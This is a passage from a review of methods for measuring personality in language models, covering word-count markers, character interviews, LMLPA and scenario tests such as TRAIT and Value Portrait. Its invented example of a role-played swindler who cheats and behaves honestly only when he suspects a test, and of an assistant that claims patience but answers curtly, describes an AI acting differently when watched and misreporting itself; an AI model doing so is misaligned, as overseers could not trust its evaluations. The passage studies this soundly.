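Even among people, the link between a language marker and a trait depends on the setting. In the meta-analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues, anger words correlated with conscientiousness at −.15 in informal language and −.05 in more formal language. Text length correlated with extraversion at .23 in speech and .03 in writing. A marker that is weaker in people's more formal language may well be weaker still in a chatbot's report.

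Word use also varies with a writer's experience of a type of writing. According to *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026), first-person pronouns, contractions and words such as "well" and "anyway" help distinguish older reports by students from reports by experts and language models. Earlier research had found these features more common in novices' writing. A model that uses few first-person pronouns in a statistics report may just be following the conventions of expert writing.

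There is also direct evidence that training changes style. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, found that base models, which have not had instruction training, often matched human style better than instruction-tuned ones, though this varied by language. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that each model's style differs from human writing in its own way, and that these differences depend on genre, so no single correction would work for all models and tasks.

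A model's release date may affect its style more than its developer does. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) analyzed texts that models wrote on health misinformation and found that a model's generation, 2024 or 2026, predicted stylistic features better than its family. The 2024 models wrote more formally and used more nouns derived from verbs, while the 2026 models wrote more directly and argumentatively. A researcher who uses linguistic markers to compare an older and a newer assistant could mistake this general shift for a difference in agreeableness. The paper suggests that developers may buy training text from the same providers, which would change the style of competing models together.

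Some markers may still work on model text. Models learned from human writing, in which angry words and hostile acts often occur together, and some of those associations probably survive training. In the stories that Jiang and colleagues studied, anxiety words followed the human pattern but achievement words did not, so each marker needs a new test on model text. Researchers could have people rate replies from many default assistants, find the counts that predict the ratings, and check those counts on models they had left out. That would validate the counts as measures of how the models come across, but researchers would still need to compare the counts with behavior.

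### Which markers survived rewriting

*Secret Keepers* (2024) used models that are now old, but it shows in detail how a model's wording affects the markers of personality in human writing. Sourati and colleagues took 2,348 stream-of-consciousness essays whose writers had completed a Big Five questionnaire. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro rewrite each essay twice, once with a prompt to rephrase it and once with a prompt to use the best syntax and grammar. A comparison of embeddings indicated that the meaning hardly changed. They then correlated the word counts of the rewritten essays with the writers' traits.

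In the table, each group of three values gives the results for Gemini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, in that order.

| Trait | Counted feature | Original | Rephrased | Grammar and syntax revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Negative emotion | .19 | .18, .20, .21 | .15, .21, .18 |
| Neuroticism | "I", "me", "mine" | .15 | −.02, .16, .15 | .15, .14, .12 |
| Neuroticism | Anger | .07 | .06, .07, .05 | .06, .07, .06 |
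| Extraversion | Affiliation ("friend", "community") | .11 | .09, .11, .09 | .10, .11, .13 |
| Agreeableness | Anger | −.09 | −.08, −.11, −.08 | −.10, −.08, −.10 |
| Agreeableness | Swearing | −.12 | −.03, −.06, −.03 | −.08, −.08, −.08 |
| Conscientiousness | Swearing | −.11 | −.01, −.07, −.03 | −.05, −.09, −.08 |
| Openness | Long words | .09 | .04, .00, .04 | .07, −.01, .03 |

Negative emotion words remained a marker of neuroticism in all six versions of the essays, affiliation words a marker of extraversion, and anger words a marker of agreeableness. The link between openness and long words disappeared, probably because the models replaced the essay writers' vocabulary with their own. Swearing became a much less useful marker when the models could rephrase freely. The link between neuroticism and first-person pronouns held in five versions but disappeared when Gemini rephrased the essays.

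The paper also lists anger words as a lost marker of neuroticism, but their correlation with it fell only from .07 to between .05 and .07. With this many essays and such a strict significance threshold, a correlation has to reach about .07 to be significant, so a tiny drop can change a marker from "preserved" to "lost".

The correlations that survived rewriting describe the human authors. If an anxious student wrote about dreading a test, the rewritten essay still mentioned the dread, because the model had to preserve the meaning. A chatbot answering a question isn't rewriting anyone's essay, and its negative emotion words may come from the user's problem. The correlation between these words and neuroticism in the rewritten essays is therefore not evidence that they measure neuroticism in the model.

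A later study by the same group, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), shows how a model's style can look like a trait. It used the same number of essays but replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3. The researchers trained classifiers on the original essays to predict whether each author was high or low on a trait. The average F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, was .658 for the originals and .602 for the rewritten versions. Random guessing scored .514, so the classifiers lost almost 40 percent of their advantage over guessing.

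Rewriting the essays with language models also made the classifiers more likely to label the authors as high in openness and agreeableness and low in extraversion, with the largest shift for extraversion. The authors' personalities had not changed, so the shifts must come from the models' wording. A classifier trained on people's writing might well label a default assistant open, agreeable and introverted for the same reason, although the study tested rewritten essays, not a chatbot's own replies.

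### Where counts help and what they miss

Counts are most useful for detecting changes in style. If a developer updates a chatbot and runs the same fifty requests again, a program can show within seconds that apologies have doubled or that sentences have become shorter. Repeating the analysis on a million replies takes little computation. Because counts don't depend on a judge model, they can also help researchers check its ratings. If its agreeableness ratings rise with the number of exclamation marks, researchers can vary the exclamation marks in an experiment to test whether they affect the ratings.

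*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) combines LIWC, a trained Big Five classifier and a judge model to score dialogues between model agents. LIWC and the classifier work without the context of the conversation, while the judge reads the whole dialogue. Words often depend on that context for their meaning. For example, "Wonderful, another brilliant plan" scores high on positive words whether the writer is delighted or sarcastic.

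Refusals are a common problem when scoring chatbot text by word counts. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" has eight words, so counting "help" as a prosocial word makes the sentence 12.5 percent prosocial. The score is the same whether the chatbot refused to write a threatening letter or to give a cake recipe.

Word counts also miss the content of advice. Suppose a user is angry about a neighbor's hedge. One chatbot suggests a friendly conversation, and another explains how to poison the hedge. If both say "please" and "thank you" equally often and avoid angry words, LIWC may give them the same scores on every marker of agreeableness.

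## Interviewing models and role-play characters

Fifty replies about spreadsheets may not show how a chatbot treats a rude user. A researcher can instead ask the model, "How do you respond when someone insults you?" and let it answer in its own words. In a structured interview, the researcher asks every subject the same questions and scores all the answers by the same rules.

The interviewer first elicits answers in prose, and a person or a judge model then turns them into trait scores. Either stage can go wrong even when the other works.

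An interview lies between self-report and observation. An outsider assigns the score, so the subject model doesn't have to rate itself a 4 or a 5, but the evidence is still the model's account of itself. For example, a model that answers "I stay polite and try to find out what upset them" has described politeness, but it could show it only after someone insulted it.

Better scoring can't close the gap between what a model claims in its answers and how it behaves. Suppose a judge's scores correlate with the claims at .92, and the claims correlate with the model's behavior at .30. If nothing else connects the scores with the behavior, the two will correlate at about $.92 \times .30 = .28$, and a perfect judge would raise this only to .30.

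### Interviews with 32 characters

In *INCHARACTER*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) interviewed chatbots that played 32 well-known, mostly fictional characters, including Hermione Granger and James Bond. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, each with a description of its character in the prompt and a store of the character's past dialogue to draw on. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro, so these are results for 2023 models.

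The questions came from 14 psychological scales, which cover topics such as the Big Five, manipulativeness, attachment to partners and interest in various careers. A language model rewrote each item as a question, and the researchers checked the wording. For example, "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences" became a question about whether the character values such experiences. The chatbot received each question in a new conversation, so that one answer couldn't influence the next.

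Wang and colleagues scored the answers in three ways:

- The judge converted each answer into a questionnaire option, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the usual scoring rules did the rest.
- The judge again converted single answers, but the options named the trait, such as "introverted" and "extroverted".
- The judge read three or four answers about the same trait together and rated the character on the trait as a whole. The final score was the average over these batches.

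The researchers checked the judges by scoring 100 cases by hand for each task. GPT-4's whole-trait ratings correlated with the human scores at about .92 and were 89 percent accurate. Of the 100 ratings, 82 were less than a point from the human score, 14 were exactly one point off and received half credit, and 4 were further away, mostly where a character had contradicted itself.

The researchers then checked whether the scores fit the characters, using labels from the Personality Database, a website where fans vote on the traits of fictional characters. They counted a character as high on a trait if more than 60 percent of the votes were for "high" and as low if fewer than 40 percent were, and left out the traits in between. The table gives the results with GPT-4 as the judge, though in the self-report rows its only role was to extract the chosen option from replies that contained more than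 a number. The 16 Personalities is a popular online test that sorts people into four-letter types such as INTJ.

| Method | Correlation with human scorers | Big Five traits correct | All five traits correct | 16 Personalities dimensions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | – | 63.3% | 7.3% | 65.6% |
| Self-report with reasoning first | – | 67.1% | 9.4% | 66.9% |
| Interview, answers converted singly | .60 | 64.3% | 6.2% | 75.5% |
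| Interview, options name the trait | .85 | 72.2% | 14.6% | 80.2% |
| Interview, whole-trait rating | .92 | 76.6% | 31.2% | 80.7% |

The interview matched the fans' view of the characters more closely than self-report did, and its best result was 80.7 percent, on the 16 Personalities. On the Big Five, its lead depended on how the answers were scored. When GPT-4 converted the answers one at a time, the interview did hardly better than self-report (64.3 versus 63.3 percent), so letting the character answer in prose can't explain the whole gain. When Gemini converted them the same way, the interview reached 72.2 percent.

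Self-report was also at a disadvantage because some characters refused to pick a number, as a rebellious character might, and the researchers scored each refusal as neutral. The size of the interview's lead also depends on whose labels count as correct. Measured against additional labels from two or three invited people who knew each character, the interview was right for 67.5 percent of Big Five traits and self-report for 60.1 percent.

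Accuracy varied widely by trait. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the interview ratings matched the fans' ratings on agreeableness for 30 of 32 characters, but on extraversion for only 19 of 32, which is not clearly better than guessing. Extraversion shows in how people talk, and separate answers to set questions give the judge little evidence of that.

Models can agree with whatever they are asked in interviews, too. The researchers asked the same Big Five questions of versions of the 32 characters on character.ai, a character chatbot platform. GPT-4 classified 65.8 percent of the answers as agreement and 17.1 percent as disagreement. One chatbot played Zhong Li, a composed figure from the video game *Genshin Impact*. When asked whether he was prone to worrying that things would get worse, he nodded solemnly and described worrying all the time. The GPT-3.5 version answered that worrying solves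 nothing. Questions that begin with "do you" or "are you" suggest an answer more strongly than "How do you feel about the future?" would.

### Characters without names

As with public figures, GPT-4 could score Hermione Granger from memory, so Wang and colleagues replaced the characters' names in the judge's prompts. This helps, but a character's answers can still reveal who they are. For example, Zhong Li's answer about art mentions Liyue, his homeland in a video game, and a judge that knows the game would recognize him.

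The prompts for the chatbots that played the characters still included the characters' names. Hermione's prompt contained the instruction to act like "Hermione from Harry Potter" and a description of her as smart, diligent and confident. The match with the fans' labels may therefore come from what GPT-3.5 had learned about Hermione, from the adjectives in the prompt, or from both.

Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tested how much role-play depends on the character's name. They replaced the name with a placeholder in everything the role-playing model read and restored it before scoring. The models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, are newer than those in the InCharacter study but no longer current. The scores measure how well a reply fits the character rather than personality traits.

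On CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark with 77 characters, a scoring model rates replies from 1 to 5. Without the character's name, the average score for character consistency fell from 2.88 to 2.79 for GPT-4o and from 3.25 to 3.23 for Gemini, and stayed at 2.91 for Llama. Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. On a second benchmark, RoleAgentBench, a judge model compared pairs of replies and more often chose the one written with the name.

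These drops are small, but they probably understate how much the models rely on memory. Harry Potter's profile still mentioned his friends Ron and Hermione, and Peng and Chen acknowledge that a model could identify a character from such details. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing characters. In *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) created 68 characters, such as an outgoing astronaut who paints, and wrote 50 interview questions for each. However, they scored how well the chatbots stayed in character, not the traits their answers expressed.

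Peng and Chen also tried to make up for the missing name by adding a four-letter personality type to the prompt, with an explanation of the letters. The type came from the model's self-report in the role, an interview, or fans' votes. They tested this on the 43 CharacterEval characters with votes, always leaving out the names.

| Model | No type given | Type from self-report | Type from interview | Type from fans |
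|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.80 | 2.98 | 2.96 | 2.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.25 | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.29 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.90 | 2.89 | 2.88 | 2.89 |

Including the personality type raised GPT-4o's character consistency by up to 0.17 points. This is more than the 0.09 points by which removing the name had lowered it, although the two figures come from different sets of characters. Gemini gained very little and Llama nothing, so on this measure the paper's conclusion that personality information consistently improves role-play holds only for GPT-4o. The paired comparisons on RoleAgentBench were more favorable. Two psychology graduate students who compared Gemini's replies for five Harry Potter characters also preferred the versions with a type.

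It is less clear that the type made GPT-4o more faithful to the character. With the self-reported type, its score for behavior that fit the persona rose from 2.54 to 3.34, but its score for accurate knowledge of the character fell from 3.02 to 2.92. Some of the gain may come from livelier writing, since in one printed example the unnamed Draco Malfoy scoffs and crosses his arms only when given a type. Peng and Chen did not test randomly chosen types, which would show whether the right type matters.

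The interview was no better than self-report as a source of types. This is compatible with the InCharacter result, because a type can help a role-player without being very accurate.

### A questionnaire rewritten for language models

A default assistant has no fan votes on its traits, and many questionnaire items don't apply to it. *LMLPA* (Language Model Linguistic Personality Assessment) rewrites the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory as open questions about a model's writing. The item "is depressed, blue" became a question about how far the model generates text "expressing sadness, hopelessness, or low energy". Five people with experience in psychology reviewed the questions. One of them proposed measuring a forgiving nature by asking whether the model stays kind when a user is rude.

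The prompt introduces the questions as a personality test. The subject model has to answer each one in a single sentence that includes "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never" and gives a reason. A judge model then rates each answer from 1 to 5 on the relevant trait, and the trait score is the average over that trait's questions. This is closer to a questionnaire than to a conversation, because the five adverbs form a rating scale. Announcing the test is also the kind of cue that Salecha and colleagues linked to socially desirable answers.

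The developers tested the procedure mainly on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. Its ratings of 44 answers agreed well with those of three human raters, with correlations of .83 to .88. Cronbach's alpha, calculated from 250 personas, was between .87 and .94 for the five traits, but it may be lower for default assistants.

*LMLPA* also reports that the interview is much less sensitive to the order of the options. When the researchers reversed the scale on the ordinary questionnaire, 16 of GPT-4 Turbo's 44 answers changed, and the weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was .40. When they reversed the judge's scale in the interview, only 6 of 44 scores changed, and kappa was .88. But reversing the questionnaire affects the subject rather than the judge, so a fairer comparison is with a test in which they reversed the order of the adverbs in the subject's interview prompt.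 Seven answers changed in substance, and kappa was .73. That is still an improvement on .40, though with 44 questions the confidence intervals overlap.

The evidence for validity is weaker. The researchers used principal component analysis to look for groups of questions whose scores rise and fall together across the personas. Five traits should give five groups, but they found four. Agreeableness and extraversion each had their own group. The conscientiousness questions were spread over the other groups, mostly those dominated by openness and neuroticism.

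The developers suggest that some traits overlap when they are expressed only in language. The overlap could also come from their persona prompts. To produce low openness, they told the model to be "unintelligent" and "unanalytical", among other things. A model playing that role will probably also say that it doesn't check its answers for errors, which lowers its conscientiousness score.

The paper calls convergent and discriminant validity "not applicable" because no other questionnaire of this kind existed, but testing them doesn't require one. The researchers could have had people rate the model's ordinary replies and checked whether the ratings matched the interview scores.

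The interview's developers checked whether the scores followed the personality in the prompt. For GPT-4 Turbo and two small open models, the scores mostly rose with the prompted level but seldom reached the extremes. Models told to be extremely disagreeable mostly scored 2 or 3 on agreeableness. With Llama 3, neuroticism even fell to about 2 at the highest prompted level. The developers attribute this to safeguards against extreme behavior. The interview can't show whether these models would also have acted more mildly than instructed or only described themselves that way.

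Many of the questions are about behavior that a researcher could observe directly. One is about how much the model uses exclamation points, which a program can count. Another is about whether its responses on artistic topics have a limited range. GPT-4 Turbo answered that its range is often limited because it feels "more comfortable sticking to what I know". The human raters and the judge models scored that sentence without seeing any of the model's creative writing, so their scores reflect what the model claims about its creativity.

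### A swindler and a curt assistant

Checking interview scores against a character's known traits can reward poor role-play. In an invented example, a chatbot plays Victor, a swindler whose prompt says he cheats his friends and pretends to be honest. The interviewer asks whether he keeps his promises, and he answers, "Always. My word is all I have." A judge that believes him will wrongly rate him as agreeable, even though the chatbot has played him as the prompt describes. A worse role-player might have confessed to the swindles and received the correct score.

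Follow-up questions work better if the interviewer knows Victor's history. Asking him for an example of a kept promise won't help, because he can invent a good one. If the interviewer asks, "What happened to the money your brother lent you?", he has to confess or contradict the record, which the judge can compare with his answer. Without a record, the interviewer can ask about the same event in several separate conversations, because a chatbot that has to invent the story each time may give different versions. The judge has to read the versions together, since each can look convincing on its own.

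The most direct test is a task inside the interview. The interviewer could promise Victor 50 dollars, say it has been sent, and ask him to confirm the amount for the files, while the transfer message shows 500. If Victor confirms 50 and doesn't mention the extra 450, the judge has seen him cheat. The test works only if Victor thinks nobody will check, because a clever swindler acts honestly when he suspects a test.

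In the second case, the subject is a default assistant. It says it is always patient and happy to explain things as often as necessary, but when a user asks for clarification a third time, it replies, "See above." The assistant isn't necessarily lying, since training can shape self-description and behavior separately.

Asking an assistant more questions about its patience will mostly produce more claims of patience. Asking for an example also fails, because in a fresh conversation the assistant has no earlier users to recall. A task would easily show whether the claims match the assistant's behavior. For example, the interviewer could ask for an explanation of compound interest, pretend to misunderstand it, and ask again four times. The judge would then rate the fifth explanation for patience.

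Neither published method would detect the curtness. InCharacter asks each question in a new conversation, so the model never has to repeat itself. LMLPA limits every answer to one sentence, which makes all models equally curt.

Follow-up questions can still reveal something about this assistant if the judge considers how it answers. If it replies "As I said, I am patient" after ten questions on the same point, that is evidence of impatience. Researchers can have one judge score what the answers claim and another score how the model treats the interviewer. An assistant might then get 4.8 for claimed patience and 2.5 for shown patience. The second score is fully an observer rating because it is based on the assistant's behavior rather than its description of itself.

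Follow-up questions and tasks also make subjects harder to compare. An interviewer who improvises will press a talkative model on different points than a terse one, so differences in their scores may reflect the questions. A script can fix the follow-ups in advance, for example by requiring two requests for clarification after every answer. It should also give every subject the same tasks at the same point in the conversation.

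## Scenario questions and situational judgment tests

Situational judgment tests, which employers use with job applicants, give every subject the same situations and response options and score all answers with the same key. This avoids the problem of improvised interviews, where the questions can vary from subject to subject.

*Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from a German test of self-consciousness, which is part of neuroticism. Test-takers imagine that they are giving a presentation when two colleagues start laughing and whispering. They score 1 point for checking their clothes or losing their train of thought, and 0 for carrying on or asking the two whether something was unclear.

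### What one would do and what one should do

The German item ends with "What would you do?" In other tests, the question is what one should do or which response is best. Papers on language models don't always distinguish between these instructions. Li and colleagues define the tests as measuring how people would likely behave, while Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, describe the task as giving the most appropriate response.

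The wording of the question matters because a careless accountant still knows that accountants should check their figures. He will pick the careful option when asked what one should do, which shows only that he knows the rules. A question about what he would do requires him to predict his own behavior, so an honest answer reveals his carelessness. But an applicant who wants the job may give the "should" answer to both questions.

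A language model may do the same without trying to impress anyone. Its developers trained it to give good answers, and a list of lettered options looks like an exam question with a correct answer. It also has no past conduct to recall, so it has little basis for predicting what it would do. The most approved option is then the most likely output under either instruction.

Here is an invented item for conscientiousness:

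> You are preparing a travel budget for a user who needs it in a few minutes. You notice that the hotel price comes from last year's list. What would you do?
>
> A. Look up this year's price and correct the total before sending the budget.
> B. Send the budget and mark the hotel price as out of date.
> C. Send the budget as it is, since the price has probably changed little.
> D. Send the budget and correct the price if the user complains.

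Options A and B earn 1 point and C and D earn 0, so a model that earns 6 points on eight items scores 75 out of 100. The researcher should also run every item with the options in reverse order. A model that picks the first option both times then gets 1 point for A and 0 for D, and the average of .5 correctly favors neither answer.

Researchers can check whether a "would" question measures anything beyond knowledge by changing its last line to "What should you do?" If a model's answers to the two versions match on every item, there is no evidence that it does. Harder trade-offs help because they leave no obviously best option. In the travel item, looking up the price takes up the user's time, but most readers will still see which answers a test developer would reward.

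### From 71 questionnaire items to 8,000 scenarios

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, built a scenario test called TRAIT. It covers the Big Five and the "Dark Triad", which consists of Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. They constructed it in four steps:

1. They took 71 items from the Big Five Inventory and a short Dark Triad questionnaire, such as "I'm outgoing and sociable."
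2. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions. One of them is about preferring sociable hobbies to solitary ones.
3. For each description, they drew 20 everyday situations at random from a database of common events and their usual consequences. GPT-4 picked the five most relevant and wrote a scenario and a question for each.
4. Each of the resulting 8,000 questions got four options, two typical of people high on the trait and two typical of people low on it.

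In TRAIT's printed sample, someone who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful, and asks, "What should I do?" Walking alone is sensible advice for a person who wants peace, but TRAIT counts recommending it toward low extraversion in the model.

Two psychology professionals read 200 items and guessed with 97.5 percent accuracy whether an option was meant to be high or low on a trait. Their accuracy supports the scoring key, but it also suggests a model could easily recognize which trait an option stands for.

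Lee and colleagues compared TRAIT with two ordinary questionnaires and with Anthropic-Eval, a set of 8,000 yes-or-no statements written by a language model. The table gives percentages for the Big Five, averaged over eight models.

| Measure | Big Five Inventory | IPIP-NEO (300 items) | Anthropic-Eval | TRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that moved in the direction of a persona prompt | 45.0 | 40.0 | 62.5 | 77.5 |
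| Refusals, free answers | 53.9 | 49.5 | 41.7 | 3.1 |
| Refusals, multiple choice | 30.8 | 28.1 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| Answers that changed with a different prompt | 37.2 | 44.5 | 27.2 | 31.6 |
| Answers that changed with the option order | 62.0 | 62.3 | 36.7 | 33.5 |
| Answers that changed with a paraphrased item | 22.9 | 24.5 | 27.1 | 24.5 |

TRAIT's clearest advantage is that the models hardly ever refused a scenario. Its advantage in reliability is smaller. Averaged over the last three rows, 29.8 percent of the models' answers to TRAIT changed, compared with 30.3 percent for Anthropic-Eval, and a third of the TRAIT answers changed when the options were reordered. The comparison with the ordinary questionnaires is also uneven, because a five-step scale offers more ways to give a different answer.

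The evidence for TRAIT's validity is weaker. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the items by facet and found that TRAIT covers the facets of each trait more evenly than Anthropic-Eval does. They also told the models to be high or low on a trait and counted how often the score moved in that direction, which they call internal validity. This shows that persona prompts affect the choices. Neither check compares the choices with the models' behavior outside the test.

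The profiles describe nine models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a Claude Sonnet model and several small open models. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4 scored 86 for agreeableness and Claude 87, and both scored between 0 and 11 on the Dark Triad traits. The five models with assistant training averaged 91.0 for conscientiousness and 32.8 for extraversion, compared with 81.7 and 46.9 for the four without it. A mean conscientiousness score of 91 leaves little room for differences between assistants, as one would expect if models mostly recognize the approved answer.

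Those two groups contain different models, so Lee and colleagues also followed one model, Llama 2 7B, through its training. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on example answers, raised agreeableness by 22.9 points and lowered extraversion by the same amount. Further training on preferences between answers then changed each trait by at most 2.7 points. Within a single trait, a model's choices often differed across the five situations written for the same description.

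### Police scenarios with one option for each trait

Yost and colleagues made the approved answer harder to identify by giving each scenario six options, all meant to be reasonable, with each representing one trait of the HEXACO model. HEXACO resembles the Big Five but adds honesty-humility, which covers sincerity and a lack of greed, and replaces neuroticism with emotionality. For example, if a police officer is handling a dispute between neighbors, the agreeable option might be to look for a compromise, and the conscientious option might be to write down both statements first.

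Specialists in personality and organizational psychology wrote 20 base scenarios from police work. A language model then produced many more by varying features such as urgency, threat level and time of day. Some answer options reflected several traits at once, which Yost and colleagues call trait bleed. A judge model rated how well each option fit its intended trait, and GPT-4.1 rewrote every option that scored below 5 out of 5.

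A psychologist and a patrol officer checked 30 of the finished scenarios. They gave the options at least 4.87 out of 5 for matching the intended traits, but gave the scenarios only 3.83 for realism. The GPT judge gave realism 5.00, so its ratings could not replace those of someone who knows police work.

The subjects were police officer personas, each with a demographic profile, a type such as "Enforcer" or "Avoider", and a scene in the style of a police memoir. Most of the results come from a single model, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, so they concern differences between personas rather than between models. Repeated runs gave nearly the same trait scores, with intraclass correlations above .86.

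The same personas also answered a HEXACO questionnaire, and scores on it correlated with the scenario scores at .25 to .35. Yost and colleagues consider this typical evidence of convergent validity, but the two measures share only 6 to 12 percent of their variance. They prefer the scenarios because the scenario scores better predicted results on other tests. Agreeableness in the scenarios correlated at .70 with EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, compared with .51 for the questionnaire's agreeableness score. But EmoBench also consists of set questions and largely tests knowledge, so the shared format could explain the correlation, as with the aggression questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues used.

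Another finding partly follows from having one option per trait. Agreeableness, openness, emotionality and honesty-humility correlated positively with EmoBench and negatively with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Conscientiousness and extraversion showed the opposite pattern. Let $p_i$ be the share of scenarios in which a persona chooses the option for trait $i$, and $B$ its score on some other test. The six shares always add up to 1, so

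$$\sum_{i=1}^{6}\operatorname{cov}(p_i,B)=\operatorname{cov}\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{6}p_i,\,B\right)=\operatorname{cov}(1,B)=0.$$

If some traits correlate positively with a test, others must correlate negatively. Yost and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates trait levels from the choices, but choices among six traits mainly show which traits are stronger than the others, so they can't easily distinguish a persona high on all six from one low on all six.

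### Real questions from users

TRAIT's situations came from a database, and the police scenarios came from experts. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) started from 104 questions that people had really asked, taken from logs of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts, and letters to the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five different responses to each question, which made 520 question-response pairs.

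The scoring key is unusual because it comes from people who have the traits. An average of 46 people rated how similar each response was to their own thoughts, and they also completed a values questionnaire and a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. A response counts toward a trait if its similarity ratings correlate at .30 or higher with the raters' scores on that trait.

Han and colleagues had reason to distrust keys based on judgment. They had people rate texts from two older collections, in which annotators or models had labeled the value each text expresses. Only 5 percent of the labels in one collection and 10 percent in the other matched the values of the people who identified with the texts. TRAIT's key has not been tested this way, since the psychologists who checked it only judged what the options seemed to express.

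A sizable minority of the links between responses and traits in the new key may be due to chance. With 46 raters, a correlation beyond ±.30 arises by chance about 4 percent of the time. Han and colleagues computed 2,600 correlations between responses and Big Five traits and found 287 that large, but they would have found about 110 even if no response were related to any trait. Many of the links are probably real, and testing the key on a second group of people would remove most of those that aren't.

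In this test, the subject model reads a user's question and one of GPT-4o's responses, then rates how similar the response is to its "own thoughts". The situations are realistic, but the score is still a self-report because the model doesn't answer the question itself.

Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires*, gave Value Portrait and standard questionnaires to ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each model, they ranked the five traits by score on Value Portrait and on the 44-item Big Five Inventory, then correlated the two rankings. The correlations ranged from −.20 to .90 and averaged .26. A correlation over only five traits is mostly noise, but the low average suggests that the two instruments give rather different profiles.

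The researchers also asked the models to name the trait or value behind each item. The models identified the trait more than 80 percent of the time on the standard questionnaires but 30.7 percent of the time on Value Portrait, where guessing among five traits would give 20 percent. Choi and colleagues argue that models answer standard questionnaires consistently because they recognize what the items measure. Accidental links between responses and traits in Value Portrait's scoring key could also explain part of the difference. For example, the key counts advice that a couple cancel their wedding out of respect for a dying father toward conscientiousness, which few readers would guess.

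The two instruments differed most when models were given personas. Changing a persona from male to female moved the models' Big Five scores by an average of 1.91 points on the 44-item questionnaire and 0.23 points on Value Portrait, compared with a difference of 0.05 between men and women in survey data. The questionnaire clearly exaggerated the gender stereotype, although accidental links would also make Value Portrait's differences smaller.

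Value Portrait did worse with heroes and villains. Models playing Harry Potter or Gandhi scored higher than models playing Voldemort or Hitler on every trait and value, including neuroticism and the desire for power. Choi and colleagues conclude that models can't apply such personas to realistic questions. A simpler explanation is that the advice, all written by GPT-4o, was sensible, and models playing villains rejected it whatever trait or value it expressed. Subtracting each persona's average rating, as Han and colleagues do in their own scoring of values, would correct for this.

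### The same format with people

Li and colleagues evaluated such a test on people, for whom the format was designed. GPT-4 wrote 40 situational items in Chinese, eight for each of five facets, and 443 people answered them along with the matching items of the NEO-PI-R, a standard Big Five questionnaire. The third column shows the estimated correlation without random error, calculated with the earlier formula for unreliable measures.

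| Facet and trait | Correlation with the questionnaire | Corrected for unreliability | Same test two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consciousness (neuroticism) | .68 | .93 | .58 |
| Gregariousness (extraversion) | .67 | .78 | .77 |
| Openness to ideas (openness) | .48 | .62 | .41 |
| Self-discipline (conscientiousness) | .44 | .60 | .65 |
| Compliance (agreeableness) | .36 | .63 | .52 |

The results are good for eight-item scales, but not uniformly. Compliance in the scenarios correlated slightly more with gregariousness and openness to ideas on the questionnaire (.39 for each) than with compliance on the questionnaire. The two-week figures come from only 80 people.

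The police personas' correlations of .25 to .35 are lower than any of the five, even though the wider spread of personas should raise them. The six-option format probably accounts for some of this. In both tests, the people were also describing themselves, and Li and colleagues did not watch any of them give a presentation. When people answer "What would you do?", they can draw on years of memories of similar situations.

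### Picking, predicting and doing

A model that picks option A in the travel-budget item has produced only a letter, and whether that counts as conscientious behavior depends on what the researcher wants to know. The choice shows which response the model favors when it sees the alternatives. A researcher could also ask for a prediction of what the model would do, without listing options, or have the model prepare the budget.

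To observe the last of these, the researcher could give the model a folder of price lists, one of them from last year, and ask for a budget without mentioning the outdated prices. The test item, by contrast, already identifies the problem and offers two good ways of dealing with it. Suppose a model notices only 60 percent of outdated prices, but corrects or flags 95 percent of those it notices. It would score about 95 percent on the test and handle $.95 \times .60 = 57$ percent of real cases properly.

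The gap can also come from training. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examines tests of sexism, racism and morality. It suggests that a blunt item such as "Women are too easily offended" can trigger safety training that stays inactive when the model writes a reference letter. A model could then reject every sexist statement on a test and still write weaker letters for women. The paper recommends behavioral tests that resemble real tasks.

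If a company uses a model to sort complaints into "refund", "ask for evidence" and "reject", the model's job is to choose an option, so a scenario test with realistic complaints is a sample of that job. Most chatbot use is different because the model has to write the response itself.

Free-text answers are a step closer to actual behavior than multiple-choice answers. *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (Dey, Khanter and colleagues, 2025) used both formats in CulturalPersonas, a set of 3,000 scenario questions covering six countries. In one Brazilian scenario, a man on his way to a meeting discovers a street festival, and the five options range from exploring it (high openness) to keeping strictly to his route. The study tested GPT-4o-mini and two small open models from 2024, which played people who had grown up in the country where each scenario was set.

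Each model picked an option and, separately, answered in one or two sentences. A program scored the written answers by how closely their meaning matched each option. For 540 answers, its scores correlated with human annotators' scores at .61 to .73, depending on the country.

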